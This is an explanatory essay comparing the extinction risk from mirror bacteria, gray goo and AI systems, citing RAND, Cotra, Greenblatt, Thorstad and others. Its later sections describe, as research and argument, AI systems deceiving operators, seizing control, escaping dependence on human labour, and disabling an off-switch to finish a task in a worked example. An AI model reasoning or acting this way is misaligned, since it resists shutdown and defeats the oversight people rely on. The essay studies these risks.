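Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, a property called chirality, or handedness. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but one will not fit where the other belongs, just as a left glove will not fit a right hand. With few exceptions, living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. People can taste left-handed glucose but cannot use it as food, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

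Neither form seems to work better than the other. According to *Microbial Primer*, a short review by Cooper and Sweere (2026), mirror DNA would store information as well as ordinary DNA, and mirror enzymes would carry out mirror images of the same reactions. A bacterium with all its molecules reversed should therefore live normally if it had suitable food. It would differ from an ordinary bacterium mainly in how it interacted with other organisms, because viruses, predators and immune cells recognise bacteria by how their own molecules fit those of the bacteria.

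Evolution could not turn an ordinary bacterium into a mirror one. It works in small steps, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that no series of such steps could reverse all of a cell's molecules together. Our ancestors' survival is therefore no evidence that mirror bacteria would be harmless, unless some already exist. Imperiale and Casadevall consider that possibility in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026). Microbiologists cannot grow an estimated 99 per cent of microbes in the laboratory, and a few of these might be mirror forms that arose separately when life began. If so, the rest of life already copes with them. Imperiale and Casadevall stress that they have no evidence that such microbes exist.

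Unlike mirror organisms, single mirror molecules cannot multiply, and the WHO does not consider them a focus of concern. Chemists have made them for decades, and they could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

### When births exceed deaths

*The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) describes biologists' earlier hope that mirror bacteria would be safe to use in risky experiments, because their mismatch with other life would keep them from feeding on most natural matter or exchanging genes with natural organisms. The recent warnings start from the same mismatch, which would also make mirror bacteria hard for other organisms to digest.

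Cooper and Sweere accept that a mirror bacterium would be short of food, because it could make little use of the sugars that ordinary bacteria prefer. But some nutrients have no handedness, including glycerol, many fatty acids and the simple salts that supply nitrogen and phosphorus, and these occur in soil, fresh water and animals' bodies. Cooper and Sweere expect the shortage to slow a mirror bacterium's growth but not starve it.

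A mirror bacterium's death rate might fall much further. The most common killers of bacteria are viruses called phages, which could not reproduce in a mirror cell because its machinery could not read their genes. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group behind the warning, says in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he is completely sure of this resistance. Single-celled predators would have trouble finding and digesting mirror bacteria. Many of the poisons bacteria use against each other would also fail.

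The argument depends on whether births would exceed deaths. If each cell divides b times a day on average and dies at a rate of d a day, then after t days a population of N cells will have become

N × e^((b − d)t)

The figures below are invented, but they show how a slow-growing bacterium could outdo a fast-growing one.

| Bacterium | Divisions per cell per day (b) | Deaths per cell per day (d) | 1,000 cells after a year |
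|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, held steady by its enemies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Mirror, with few causes of death | 0.10 | 0.02 | about 5 quadrillion |
| Mirror, with more causes of death | 0.10 | 0.12 | fewer than one |

Five quadrillion bacteria weigh about five kilograms. Growth would stop when the food ran out, and nobody knows how large the population would be by then. At the higher death rate in the last row, the bacteria would probably disappear within the year, even if no viruses or predators killed them.

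If births only just exceeded deaths, most escapes would fail. In the simplest model, the chance that one cell's descendants survive indefinitely is 1 − d/b, where b is the birth rate and d is the death rate. If b is 0.10 and d is 0.099, that chance is 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in 300 separate arrivals is 95 per cent. Cooper and Sweere likewise expect many arrivals to fail, but think that animals, travellers and ocean currents would keep carrying the bacteria to new places.

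The biotechnologist Andrew Ellington doubts that mirror bacteria would multiply faster than they died. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argues that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Ordinary microbes also eat the glycerol and fatty acids that mirror bacteria could eat, and could take them first. The first mirror bacteria would probably be too fragile to live outside a laboratory, although Cooper and Sweere do not expect that to remain true of later ones.

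Predators might also adapt. *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation*, an essay posted online, argues that predators could eat mirror organisms, and some natural bacteria can already live on left-handed glucose. Cooper and Sweere agree that predators could evolve to digest mirror cells, but they think mirror bacteria would adapt sooner. A mirror bacterium would be surrounded by food of the wrong handedness from the start, so any mutant that could use it would benefit at once. A predator would gain little from digesting mirror cells until they were common.

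In one experiment, researchers could still read a short piece of mirror DNA after a year in pond water, whereas the ordinary version lasted only a day. Natural enzymes evidently have great difficulty breaking mirror DNA down. But a living mirror cell can also die from cold or drying out, and its handedness would give it almost no protection against either.

The U.S. National Academies held a workshop on mirror biology in September 2025, and their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists the questions that participants thought were still open: whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, how they would compete for food and whether predators could eat them. One speaker noted that some substances cells produce are harmful in the opposite handedness, so natural surroundings might poison a mirror bacterium. Cooper and Sweere reply that the limited research so far has found such effects only at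 concentrations higher than those in nature. The list records individual speakers' views, which the Academies did not endorse, but it shows that nobody has good estimates of b or d outside the laboratory.

### What the immune system would miss

The immune system's first line of defence relies on receptors that recognise molecules common to many bacteria. Nearly all of those molecules are handed, so the receptors would probably not respond to their mirror versions. The cells that normally engulf bacteria would also have trouble finding mirror bacteria.

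Antibodies seem more promising, because the body can make them to fit almost any shape. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first thought this settled the matter, but changed his mind after examining the steps that come before antibody production. To produce a strong antibody response, the body usually has to detect the invader, cut up its proteins and display the pieces to other immune cells. Each step depends on handed molecules fitting together. If five steps in a row each worked half as well as usual, the response would be about 3 per cent of normal. Independent defences would hold up much better, because one could make up for another's failure. Cooper and Sweere say it is uncertain how far the immune system resembles each arrangement.

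Researchers compare the likely effect of mirror bacteria with that of two rare inherited disorders, one that disables many of the receptors the immune system uses to detect microbes and one that prevents immune cells from displaying pieces of protein. Both disorders cause severe infections from early childhood and kill 40 per cent or more of patients, even with intensive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables.

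The comparison is also imperfect because the germs that kill these patients can attach to human tissue and damage it, and Cooper and Sweere think these abilities would mostly fail in mirror form. A mirror bacterium would have to enter through a cut or a leak in the gut and then grow on the limited food it could use in the blood. It might still kill by sheer numbers. The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* describes the possible result as similar to septic shock.

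Some defences should still work. In *Mirror Image Biology*, a presentation at the Academies' workshop, Kamat (2025) lists several, including antibodies and the reactive forms of oxygen that immune cells use to kill bacteria, but warns that they might act more slowly. Immune cells can also swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres without a special receptor for them. The best evidence comes from the anthrax bacterium, whose outer coat consists of a mirror amino acid. Imperiale and Casadevall describe an experimental vaccine that made the body produce antibodies against this coat, which helped immune cells to swallow the bacteria. They conclude that mammals would have some defences, but that it would be unwise to rely on them for survival.

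The anthrax result shows that antibodies can recognise a mirror molecule. But the vaccine attached that molecule to an ordinary protein that the immune system could detect, so the result does not show that antibodies would appear in time during an infection. Researchers could test immune cells against mirror components without making a mirror organism. *Danger in the mirror* (Tom Ireland, 2026) reports that Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, calls this the next big question to check.

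Doctors would have a few treatments. Most antibiotics are handed molecules and would probably fail, but some have no handedness and should still kill mirror bacteria. Chemists could also make mirror versions of existing drugs. But antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to clear the remaining infection, and they often fail in patients without working immunity. The WHO adds that the bacteria could become resistant, and that protecting every threatened plant and animal would probably be impossible.

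### Why nobody could call it back

People have contained dangerous germs by isolating patients or killing infected animals. Neither method would work against a bacterium that also lived in soil and rivers. Cooper and Sweere compare removing it to recovering ink dropped in water.

Mirror viruses, the obvious remedy, would die out before they killed all the mirror bacteria, just as a fatal disease can die out before it kills every rat on an island. They might still reduce the bacteria's numbers, as ordinary phages do with ordinary bacteria, and that could save many lives. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who helped to write the warning, told Scientific American that he and his co-authors had not thought of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere.

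This is why the warning applies even to secure laboratories. Cooper and Sweere cite a study of roughly 70 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human actions exposed people to high-risk germs. Most were accidents, and many more incidents probably went unreported. When an ordinary germ escapes, health officials can often contain it before it spreads far, but a single escape of mirror bacteria might be enough to cause a catastrophe if they took hold. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, which would help against accidents but not against someone determined to cause harm.

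### Catastrophe or extinction?

People who agree that mirror bacteria would be dangerous describe the danger in different terms. Cooper and Sweere call them potentially devastating but do not claim they would cause human extinction. The WHO says the bacteria could plausibly cause "catastrophic harm". *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says they could threaten humanity with catastrophe "in some scenarios". Imperiale and Casadevall treat the threat to human existence as theoretical. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who began investigating the danger in 2019, goes furthest, telling Ornes that nobody had seriously challenged the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything.

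Mirror bacteria would meet more of the conditions for extinction than any natural disease. They could persist without human carriers, so they would not die out as people became scarce. They could also infect many other species, and survivors in separate places would face the same threat. They might do more harm by damaging crops than by infecting people. Subsistence farmers could keep feeding themselves if industry collapsed, but they would be no safer than anyone else from a bacterium that attacked their plants and animals.

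To kill everyone, mirror bacteria would also have to keep human deaths above births everywhere until no one was left. Few human populations have grown by more than about 4 per cent a year. If the bacteria made every population shrink by 5 per cent a year, 8.2 billion people would fall to 1,000 in about 310 years. If they halved every population each year, the same fall would take 23 years. A slow decline would give people time to build shelters with filtered air and water, grow food indoors and develop drugs. Some people might also be naturally resistant, and their children would tend to inherit the resistance.

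The bacteria might not thrive everywhere, either. The species that Cooper and Sweere use as their model grows only between 8 and 48°C, so it could not multiply outdoors in very cold places, though it might multiply inside a warm body. The few people living in such places might not survive without supplies from elsewhere.

The published argument therefore supports a prediction of catastrophe, provided that the bacteria would reproduce faster than they died and immune defences would largely fail. Extinction would require further steps that nobody has worked out in detail. To show that extinction is impossible, someone would have to explain which places or people would escape the bacteria, and nobody has done that convincingly either.

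Many of the scientists who now believe in the danger began as sceptics. George Church, a geneticist who signed the *Science* article, told *Wired* in 2010 that mirror germs could not infect us, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. Adamala had shared a grant to work towards mirror cells. Ornes reports that the group spent late 2023 and early 2024 asking experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence, and the experts could not. The warning is more credible because people reached this conclusion against their own research interests.

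Failing to disprove a claim is weaker evidence for it when nobody can run the decisive experiment. Much of the later discussion has also come from the same group. Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that members of the group set up to address the risk, and the fund asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. But Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*. Ellington remains unconvinced. He told Ornes that this risk was "about position 382" on his list of possible harms to humanity, though he wants research on it to continue.

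### How far off, and who wants to stop it

Cuéllar and colleagues know of nobody trying to create mirror bacteria, and BBC Science Focus also reported no known projects in July 2026. The WHO and the UN Scientific Advisory Board put their creation at least a decade away, and Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", which is compatible with their being several decades away. Those raising the alarm also agree that major obstacles remain, but Cuéllar and colleagues warn that heavy investment and advances in artificial intelligence could bring mirror bacteria sooner.

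Zhu mainly worries that fear of mirror organisms will hold back useful work on mirror molecules. The hardest dispute is about mirror versions of ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins. Some scientists want nobody to make mirror ribosomes because they would bring mirror life closer, while Zhu and others want them for producing medicines. There is much less disagreement about living mirror cells, since the WHO sees few benefits in them that chemists could not obtain more safely.

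UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has made the strongest official proposal, a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo told the Academies' workshop that nobody would have the means to enforce it. The WHO has encouraged governments to use the present delay to prevent the danger, and offers its general guidance on risky biological research as a starting point. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants a global forum to agree on "red lines" that researchers should not cross.

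Funders can act sooner than governments can write treaties. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has gone less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. These policies work only if nearly every large funder adopts them, because a researcher refused by one could apply to another.

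Specialists disagree about whether to ban mirror life. In a poll described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), 31 per cent of workshop participants opposed prohibition and 27 per cent supported it, but 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation. In July 2026 the policy organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and a conference in Singapore discussed the subject in September, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Kazakh news report. No government or international body has yet adopted a binding ban specifically on mirror life.

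### The rise and fall of gray goo

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described a mechanical version of the same danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), an early book on nanotechnology, the manufacture of things on the scale of molecules. He imagined microscopic "assemblers" that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. If one took 1,000 seconds to copy itself and each copy did the same, after ten hours there would be

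2^36 ≈ 69 billion

of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler pointed out that they would run out of raw materials long before that. But he also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to feed on almost anything might crowd out natural ones and reduce the living world to dust within days. He called this the gray goo problem.

Critics disputed whether such assemblers could exist. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley argued that the "fingers" needed to move single atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules with great precision. Cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself, but not that a machine could do so while being tougher than any bacterium and consuming almost everything it touched.

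In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas supposed that the machines were possible and asked how quickly they could consume the living world. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it would release heat, which he put at about 100 million joules per kilogram. All living things together have a dry weight of roughly a trillion tonnes, so converting them would release about

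10^15 kg × 10^8 J/kg = 10^23 J

Doing this in two days would produce heat almost five times as fast as the Earth absorbs it from the Sun. The machines would probably overheat, and satellites would detect their glow. Freitas calculated that machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months. He concluded that people watching for them would have time to respond.

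Freitas had ruled out the sudden disaster, but the slower one he described was still alarming, and nobody had the defences needed to stop it. He recommended constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface and a moratorium on experiments with self-replicating hardware.

Drexler himself revised the case in 2004. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody needed free-living assemblers to make things cheaply. A fixed factory of molecular machinery could do the work using specially prepared chemicals, and it could not move around, feed on plants or evolve. The paper showed that gray goo was unlikely to arise by accident, but Phoenix and Drexler still thought that someone might build a destructive replicator on purpose, though with great difficulty and little reason to. They wanted governments to prohibit this, but they considered new weapons a more pressing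 concern.

### Why one warning has held up better

Mirror bacteria and gray goo would both multiply without natural enemies. But gray goo would be a machine unlike anything that exists, while a mirror bacterium would be a reversed copy of an organism that already grows and divides. The chemistry of mirror molecules is also well understood, so biologists can examine many of the assumptions behind the warning one at a time.

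Freitas's heat limit does little to weaken the case that mirror bacteria could cause human extinction, because they would not have to spread quickly or consume all living matter to do it. They could grow slowly on the same small supplies of food as ordinary bacteria and give off no unusual heat. People might first notice them through infections that doctors could not explain.

Phoenix and Drexler's point about incentives applies better. Just as a factory could replace free-living assemblers, chemical synthesis could supply mirror molecules without mirror cells. If nobody has a good reason to make mirror bacteria, little would be lost by banning them. That makes their creation less likely, but someone might still make them out of curiosity or malice, and the biological argument would still apply.

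Critics have also had less time to find flaws in the mirror-life warning. Freitas published his limits 14 years after Drexler described gray goo, and Drexler revised his account after 18 years, while the *Science* article is less than two years old. The warning's central assumptions are also easier to test. Cooper and Sweere suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which would show how well a mirror bacterium might live on ordinary ones. If those bacteria starved, or if human immune cells reacted strongly to mirror components, the case for catastrophe would be much weaker.

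## Could AI systems kill everyone if they tried?

An AI system that set out to kill everyone could look for survivors and change its methods when people resisted, whereas mirror bacteria could kill only where they happened to grow. But unlike bacteria, it would need electricity, computer chips and some way of acting outside a computer. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND examined whether such an attempt could succeed, but not whether any system would make one.

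### RAND's search for a scenario

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered to be wiped out. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction by AI this century between 0 and 10 per cent, but the team doubted that such figures were much use to governments. They instead examined how an AI system might use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone, rather than only cause society to collapse.

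They found no plausible way for an AI system to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if every warhead in the world exploded, the blasts would miss most people, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all the farmland. A system might still start a nuclear war, for example by deceiving leaders about an attack, but some people would probably survive.

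Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design pathogens that together would kill nearly everyone they reached. But some communities would shut themselves off, and the AI system would have to find another way to kill them. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, the team could neither determine whether such pathogens were a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

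The third method was to heat the planet deliberately. Ordinary climate change would leave places where people could live, perhaps near the poles. Greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide might leave nowhere habitable, and the team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But they could not say what AI would add, since people could in principle do the same without it.

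The study therefore weakened the original hypothesis. Vermeer's summary, that extinction would be very hard but not impossible, is a fair reading of the three cases. It does not cover methods the team did not examine, and a system much more capable than its human opponents might find some. The team also notes that an attacker could combine methods, so no single one would have to reach everybody.

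Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics, because these measures would help protect against misuse by people as well as by AI. He opposes halting AI development because he thinks people value its benefits too highly to give them up for an uncertain danger. His analysis of how AI could kill everyone doesn't settle whether those benefits justify the danger.

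### Four necessary capabilities

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI system's attempt at extinction would fail unless the system had all of the following:

1. the aim of causing human extinction
2. control of the physical systems that the method required, such as weapons or factories
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover the plan in time
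4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The four capabilities an AI system would need are probably related. A system able to deceive its operators for months might also be good at breaking into a factory's computers and directing robots. If a future system had a 1 in 10 chance of acquiring each capability, its chance of acquiring all four would be 1 in 10,000 if they were unrelated, but 1 in 10 if any system that had one had them all. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also warn against multiplying such factors together in a single formula for every kind of AI disaster.

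People might supply some of what an AI system lacked. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry about two broad paths, people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. Someone could give a system the goal of causing human extinction, and workers who didn't know the plan could carry out the physical tasks. Vermeer accepts that developers might unintentionally create a system with all four capabilities, since they are already trying to make AI more autonomous.

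### What if the system took control first?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these dangers, replied soon afterwards that the study had concentrated on the wrong step. In its view, the hard step is gaining control. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, only enough to end resistance. In May 1940 German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI system that had gained control of the world in a comparable way could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

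This is a serious objection, because most of the obstacles that RAND found exist only while people can still resist. Isolated communities are a problem for an attacker if they can close their roads, and an attacker has to hide what its factories make if inspectors can shut them down. Governments have committed genocide with simple weapons once their victims could not fight back, and a system that nobody could oppose would not need secrecy or an unusual weapon.

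The bombing of Rotterdam is weaker evidence than the Observatory suggests, however. It came four days into an invasion, and the Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country. An AI system would need robots or obedient people to do that army's work. The occupation also ended after five years, because much of the world had not surrendered. The Observatory suggests that a system might manipulate people's beliefs through the media or steal money and hire helpers, but admits that this is speculative. Its reply shows that extinction could be easy after a complete loss of control, but not that such a loss would be easy to bring about.

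Nor would the system be entirely free of deadlines. As long as it relied on human workers, they could sabotage it or rebel. Suppose it had a 2 per cent chance each year of losing control. Its chance of holding on for 10 years would be

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

or 82 per cent, but its chance of holding on for 50 years would be only 36 per cent. The figure of 2 per cent is invented, but it shows why the fourth capability still matters after a takeover. The longer machines depend on people, the more chances people have to win back control.

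### Could the machines keep themselves running?

AI systems could not kill everyone in 2026. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes what AI systems would need to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that housed them. To grow, the systems would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, says they clearly lack these abilities today. The RAND team similarly expected that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down if a pandemic killed enough people.

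A system that killed everyone now would therefore destroy itself too. That gives a system that wanted to survive a strong reason not to try, but it would not restrain one that misjudged its own needs or did not care whether it survived. Such a system would still have to finish before the power failed, unless whatever it had started could kill the last survivors without its help. Vermeer and his colleagues thought it would have to keep acting after society began to collapse.

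In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when machines might become independent of humans. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within 10 years. Lee, who has written about robots and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

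Part of the disagreement is about robots' bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but they are not very useful yet. Cotra suspects their software is the main problem, and that better AI could do much more with the same machines. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with the right force. It also heals after a cut, and a human body can work for decades.

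Suppose factories made 10,000 adequate robots this year and doubled their output every year. Their total production would pass a million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. But if each robot wore out in a week, a factory making a million a year would keep only about 19,000 working at any one time. Progress in manufacturing would achieve little without progress in durability, which Lee considers harder to predict.

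His caution comes partly from watching good prototypes spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw small robots delivering lunches around a university and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Some of the delay in such cases comes from regulation and thin profits, which a system in control of the world could ignore, but it would still have to deal with worn-out motors.

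Chip factories also depend on what their workers know. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. He points to the thousands of specialists in Taiwan who know things that are hard to write down, such as the settings that keep one particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that demand for AI chips gives companies a strong reason to train AI systems on this knowledge. Future systems might also do the job badly at first and learn what they were missing by experiment.

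The remaining work is scattered across the world. A robot might do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there to do the other 1 per cent. The same is true of felling trees or replacing cables on telephone poles. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of machines. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions.

Cotra and Lee do agree that AI systems could direct human workers before machines could replace them. A system might use cameras and earpieces to guide unskilled people through each task. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before AI systems could do without human workers, though he doubts that people would put up with it. If a system took control during that period, it would have a practical reason to keep many people alive, as Butler predicted in 1863. That reason would disappear once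 robots could do the work.

Cotra also describes a route that doesn't require humanoid robots. Very capable systems might direct research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves and could do the physical work instead. This revives Drexler's idea of the assembler, which nobody has built. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent systems would probably find a solution of this kind, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

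### Losing power without dying out

An AI takeover need not end in human extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other permanent losses. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild a civilisation with a future worth having. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it, though they might still be numerous, healthy and rich.

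Even a collapse that lasted 200 years would not be irreversible if the survivors' descendants could still recover. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, so the total chance of a permanent loss has two parts:

(chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent loss) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

To use invented figures again, if AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and 5 per cent of such catastrophes led to a permanent loss, the risk of permanent loss from a catastrophe would be 0.5 per cent. Adding a 3 per cent chance that people gradually lose power would bring the total to 3.5 per cent, most of which would involve no mass death.

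RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes how the gradual version might happen. Alvin Moon, one of the three researchers behind the extinction study, and Benjamin Boudreaux used the mathematics of group decisions to model what happens as AI systems join or replace human decision-makers. A system that never cast a vote could still choose which options a committee saw. The members could then vote freely but have no real control, because they would not know what it had left out. People might later be unable to reverse the change because they had lost the necessary skills, or because removing AI from so many institutions would cost too much. In this model, AI could take over without killing anyone or having weapons or a robot army.

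Even a violent takeover might leave many people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems seized effectively all power, humans would have about a 25 per cent chance of going extinct, and about half of all people would die on average across the possible outcomes. He attributes about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion. Machines building on an enormous scale might make the Earth uninhabitable without any wish to kill people, much as farmers have destroyed animals' habitats.

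Greenblatt's scenario conflicts with the first of RAND's four requirements. Vermeer and his colleagues found that extinction would have to be deliberate, but they considered only nuclear weapons, pathogens and planetary heating. A system that already had all power could cause extinction as a side effect of large-scale industry. It would still need the fourth capability, because that industry would have to run without human workers.

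Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at only 25 per cent because he thinks keeping people alive would barely slow the machines down. He estimates that it would delay their expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. He thinks a preference of that kind is about 85 per cent likely, but a reader who accepted much of his reasoning put it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Greenblatt also calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the 25 per cent estimate is best treated as one person's guess. It is useful mainly as an example of how someone can take an AI takeover seriously and still think extinction the less likely result.

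### What would settle the disagreement?

As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, people who believe that AI could kill everyone must explain not only how a disaster would start, but also why attempts to intervene would fail and why no group would survive or adapt. If they rely on the Observatory's argument, they must also explain how a system would gain control of a world full of armed and suspicious people, and keep that control for as long as it needed their labour. They have no agreed account of this, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control.

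Even if a sudden attack would leave survivors, an AI system might still kill them later. To rule that out, sceptics would have to show that people would keep the power to stop such a system, or could regain it before machines could run without human help. Machines' dependence on human labour protects people now, but even Lee thinks it will more likely than not end eventually. Both sides could track that dependence by measuring how long robots work between repairs and how many people a new chip factory still has to employ.

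## Would an AI system ever have a reason to?

An AI system could kill everyone without hating anyone. The usual argument has three steps. First, training gives a capable system an aim that its makers did not intend. Second, resources, freedom of action and staying switched on help it achieve that aim, as they would help with most others. Third, people could die because they are in its way or because it is indifferent to them. Extinction would then be a means or a side effect, whereas RAND's researchers thought an attack would need to aim at it deliberately. The system would not need to be conscious to be a goal-directed agent.

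### Aims that nobody chose

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, not by writing its aims into it, and they cannot yet reliably tell from the numbers what it has learned to pursue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this training can go wrong. The score may be a poor measure of what the developers want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, then moved the coin. The agent ignored it and went to the old place.

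Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but it gave people desires for sweetness and sex, which they can now satisfy while using calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. A system trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that only accompanied helpfulness during training. Once it was far more capable than people, it could find ways to get what it was pursuing without them. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

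The comparison with evolution supports a weaker conclusion. Developers test AI systems and retrain them, whereas evolution could not inspect and correct what it produced. Evolution also partly succeeded, since most people still love their children. But tests show only how a system behaves during the test, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

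Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have expressed a related worry mathematically. They assume that a system is equally likely to have learned any of the aims that fit its training. Suppose it then meets a new situation, in which it can either shut down or carry on in one of nine ways. For every aim best served by shutting down, there may be nine others that fit the training just as well and are best served by carrying on. If so, the chance that the system shuts down is at most about 1 in 10, and more ways to carry on would lower it further.

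Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption behind this result. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one and can think of many things to do with it. AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake probably would not steal an albino one. This is a good reason not to estimate the danger by counting possible aims. But a system can still learn the wrong general lesson, as the agent that ignored the coin did.

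Bengio and colleagues are much more cautious than Yudkowsky and Soares. They say a severe loss of control would require a system that had sufficient capabilities, tended to use them harmfully, and operated in a setting that gave it the opportunity. They report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind.

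### Why stay switched on?

A machine cannot finish a task after somebody has turned it off. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that self-preservation would therefore help a machine achieve a wide range of aims, even if it placed no value on its own existence.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to a system, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect

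0.7 × 10 = 7

points. If it can disable the switch at a cost of 1 point, it can expect 9, so it disables the switch. But suppose the system also counts disobeying people as a loss of 5 points. Disabling the switch is then worth only 4, and it leaves the switch alone. In this example, any loss greater than 2 would be enough.

Thorstad's main objection is that the usual argument does not account for such competing aims. To show that a system would resist shutdown and go on to cause a catastrophe, someone must show that it would give human welfare and wishes very little weight. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that expects to do better by staying on will always try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that the proof leaves out the effect of being asked to stop. His dog would rather eat the things it finds on walks, but drops them when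 he tells it to. A request to stop is also evidence that something has gone wrong, and a system that cared about the consequences would take that into account.

Thorstad does not claim the missing premise is false. Yudkowsky and Soares would say it follows from the first step, since a system whose aims came out wrong might give people no weight. Thorstad and these two writers therefore disagree about shutdown mostly because they disagree about how badly training can fail. Thorstad's reply also depends on someone making the request, and people who had not noticed the danger would not make it.

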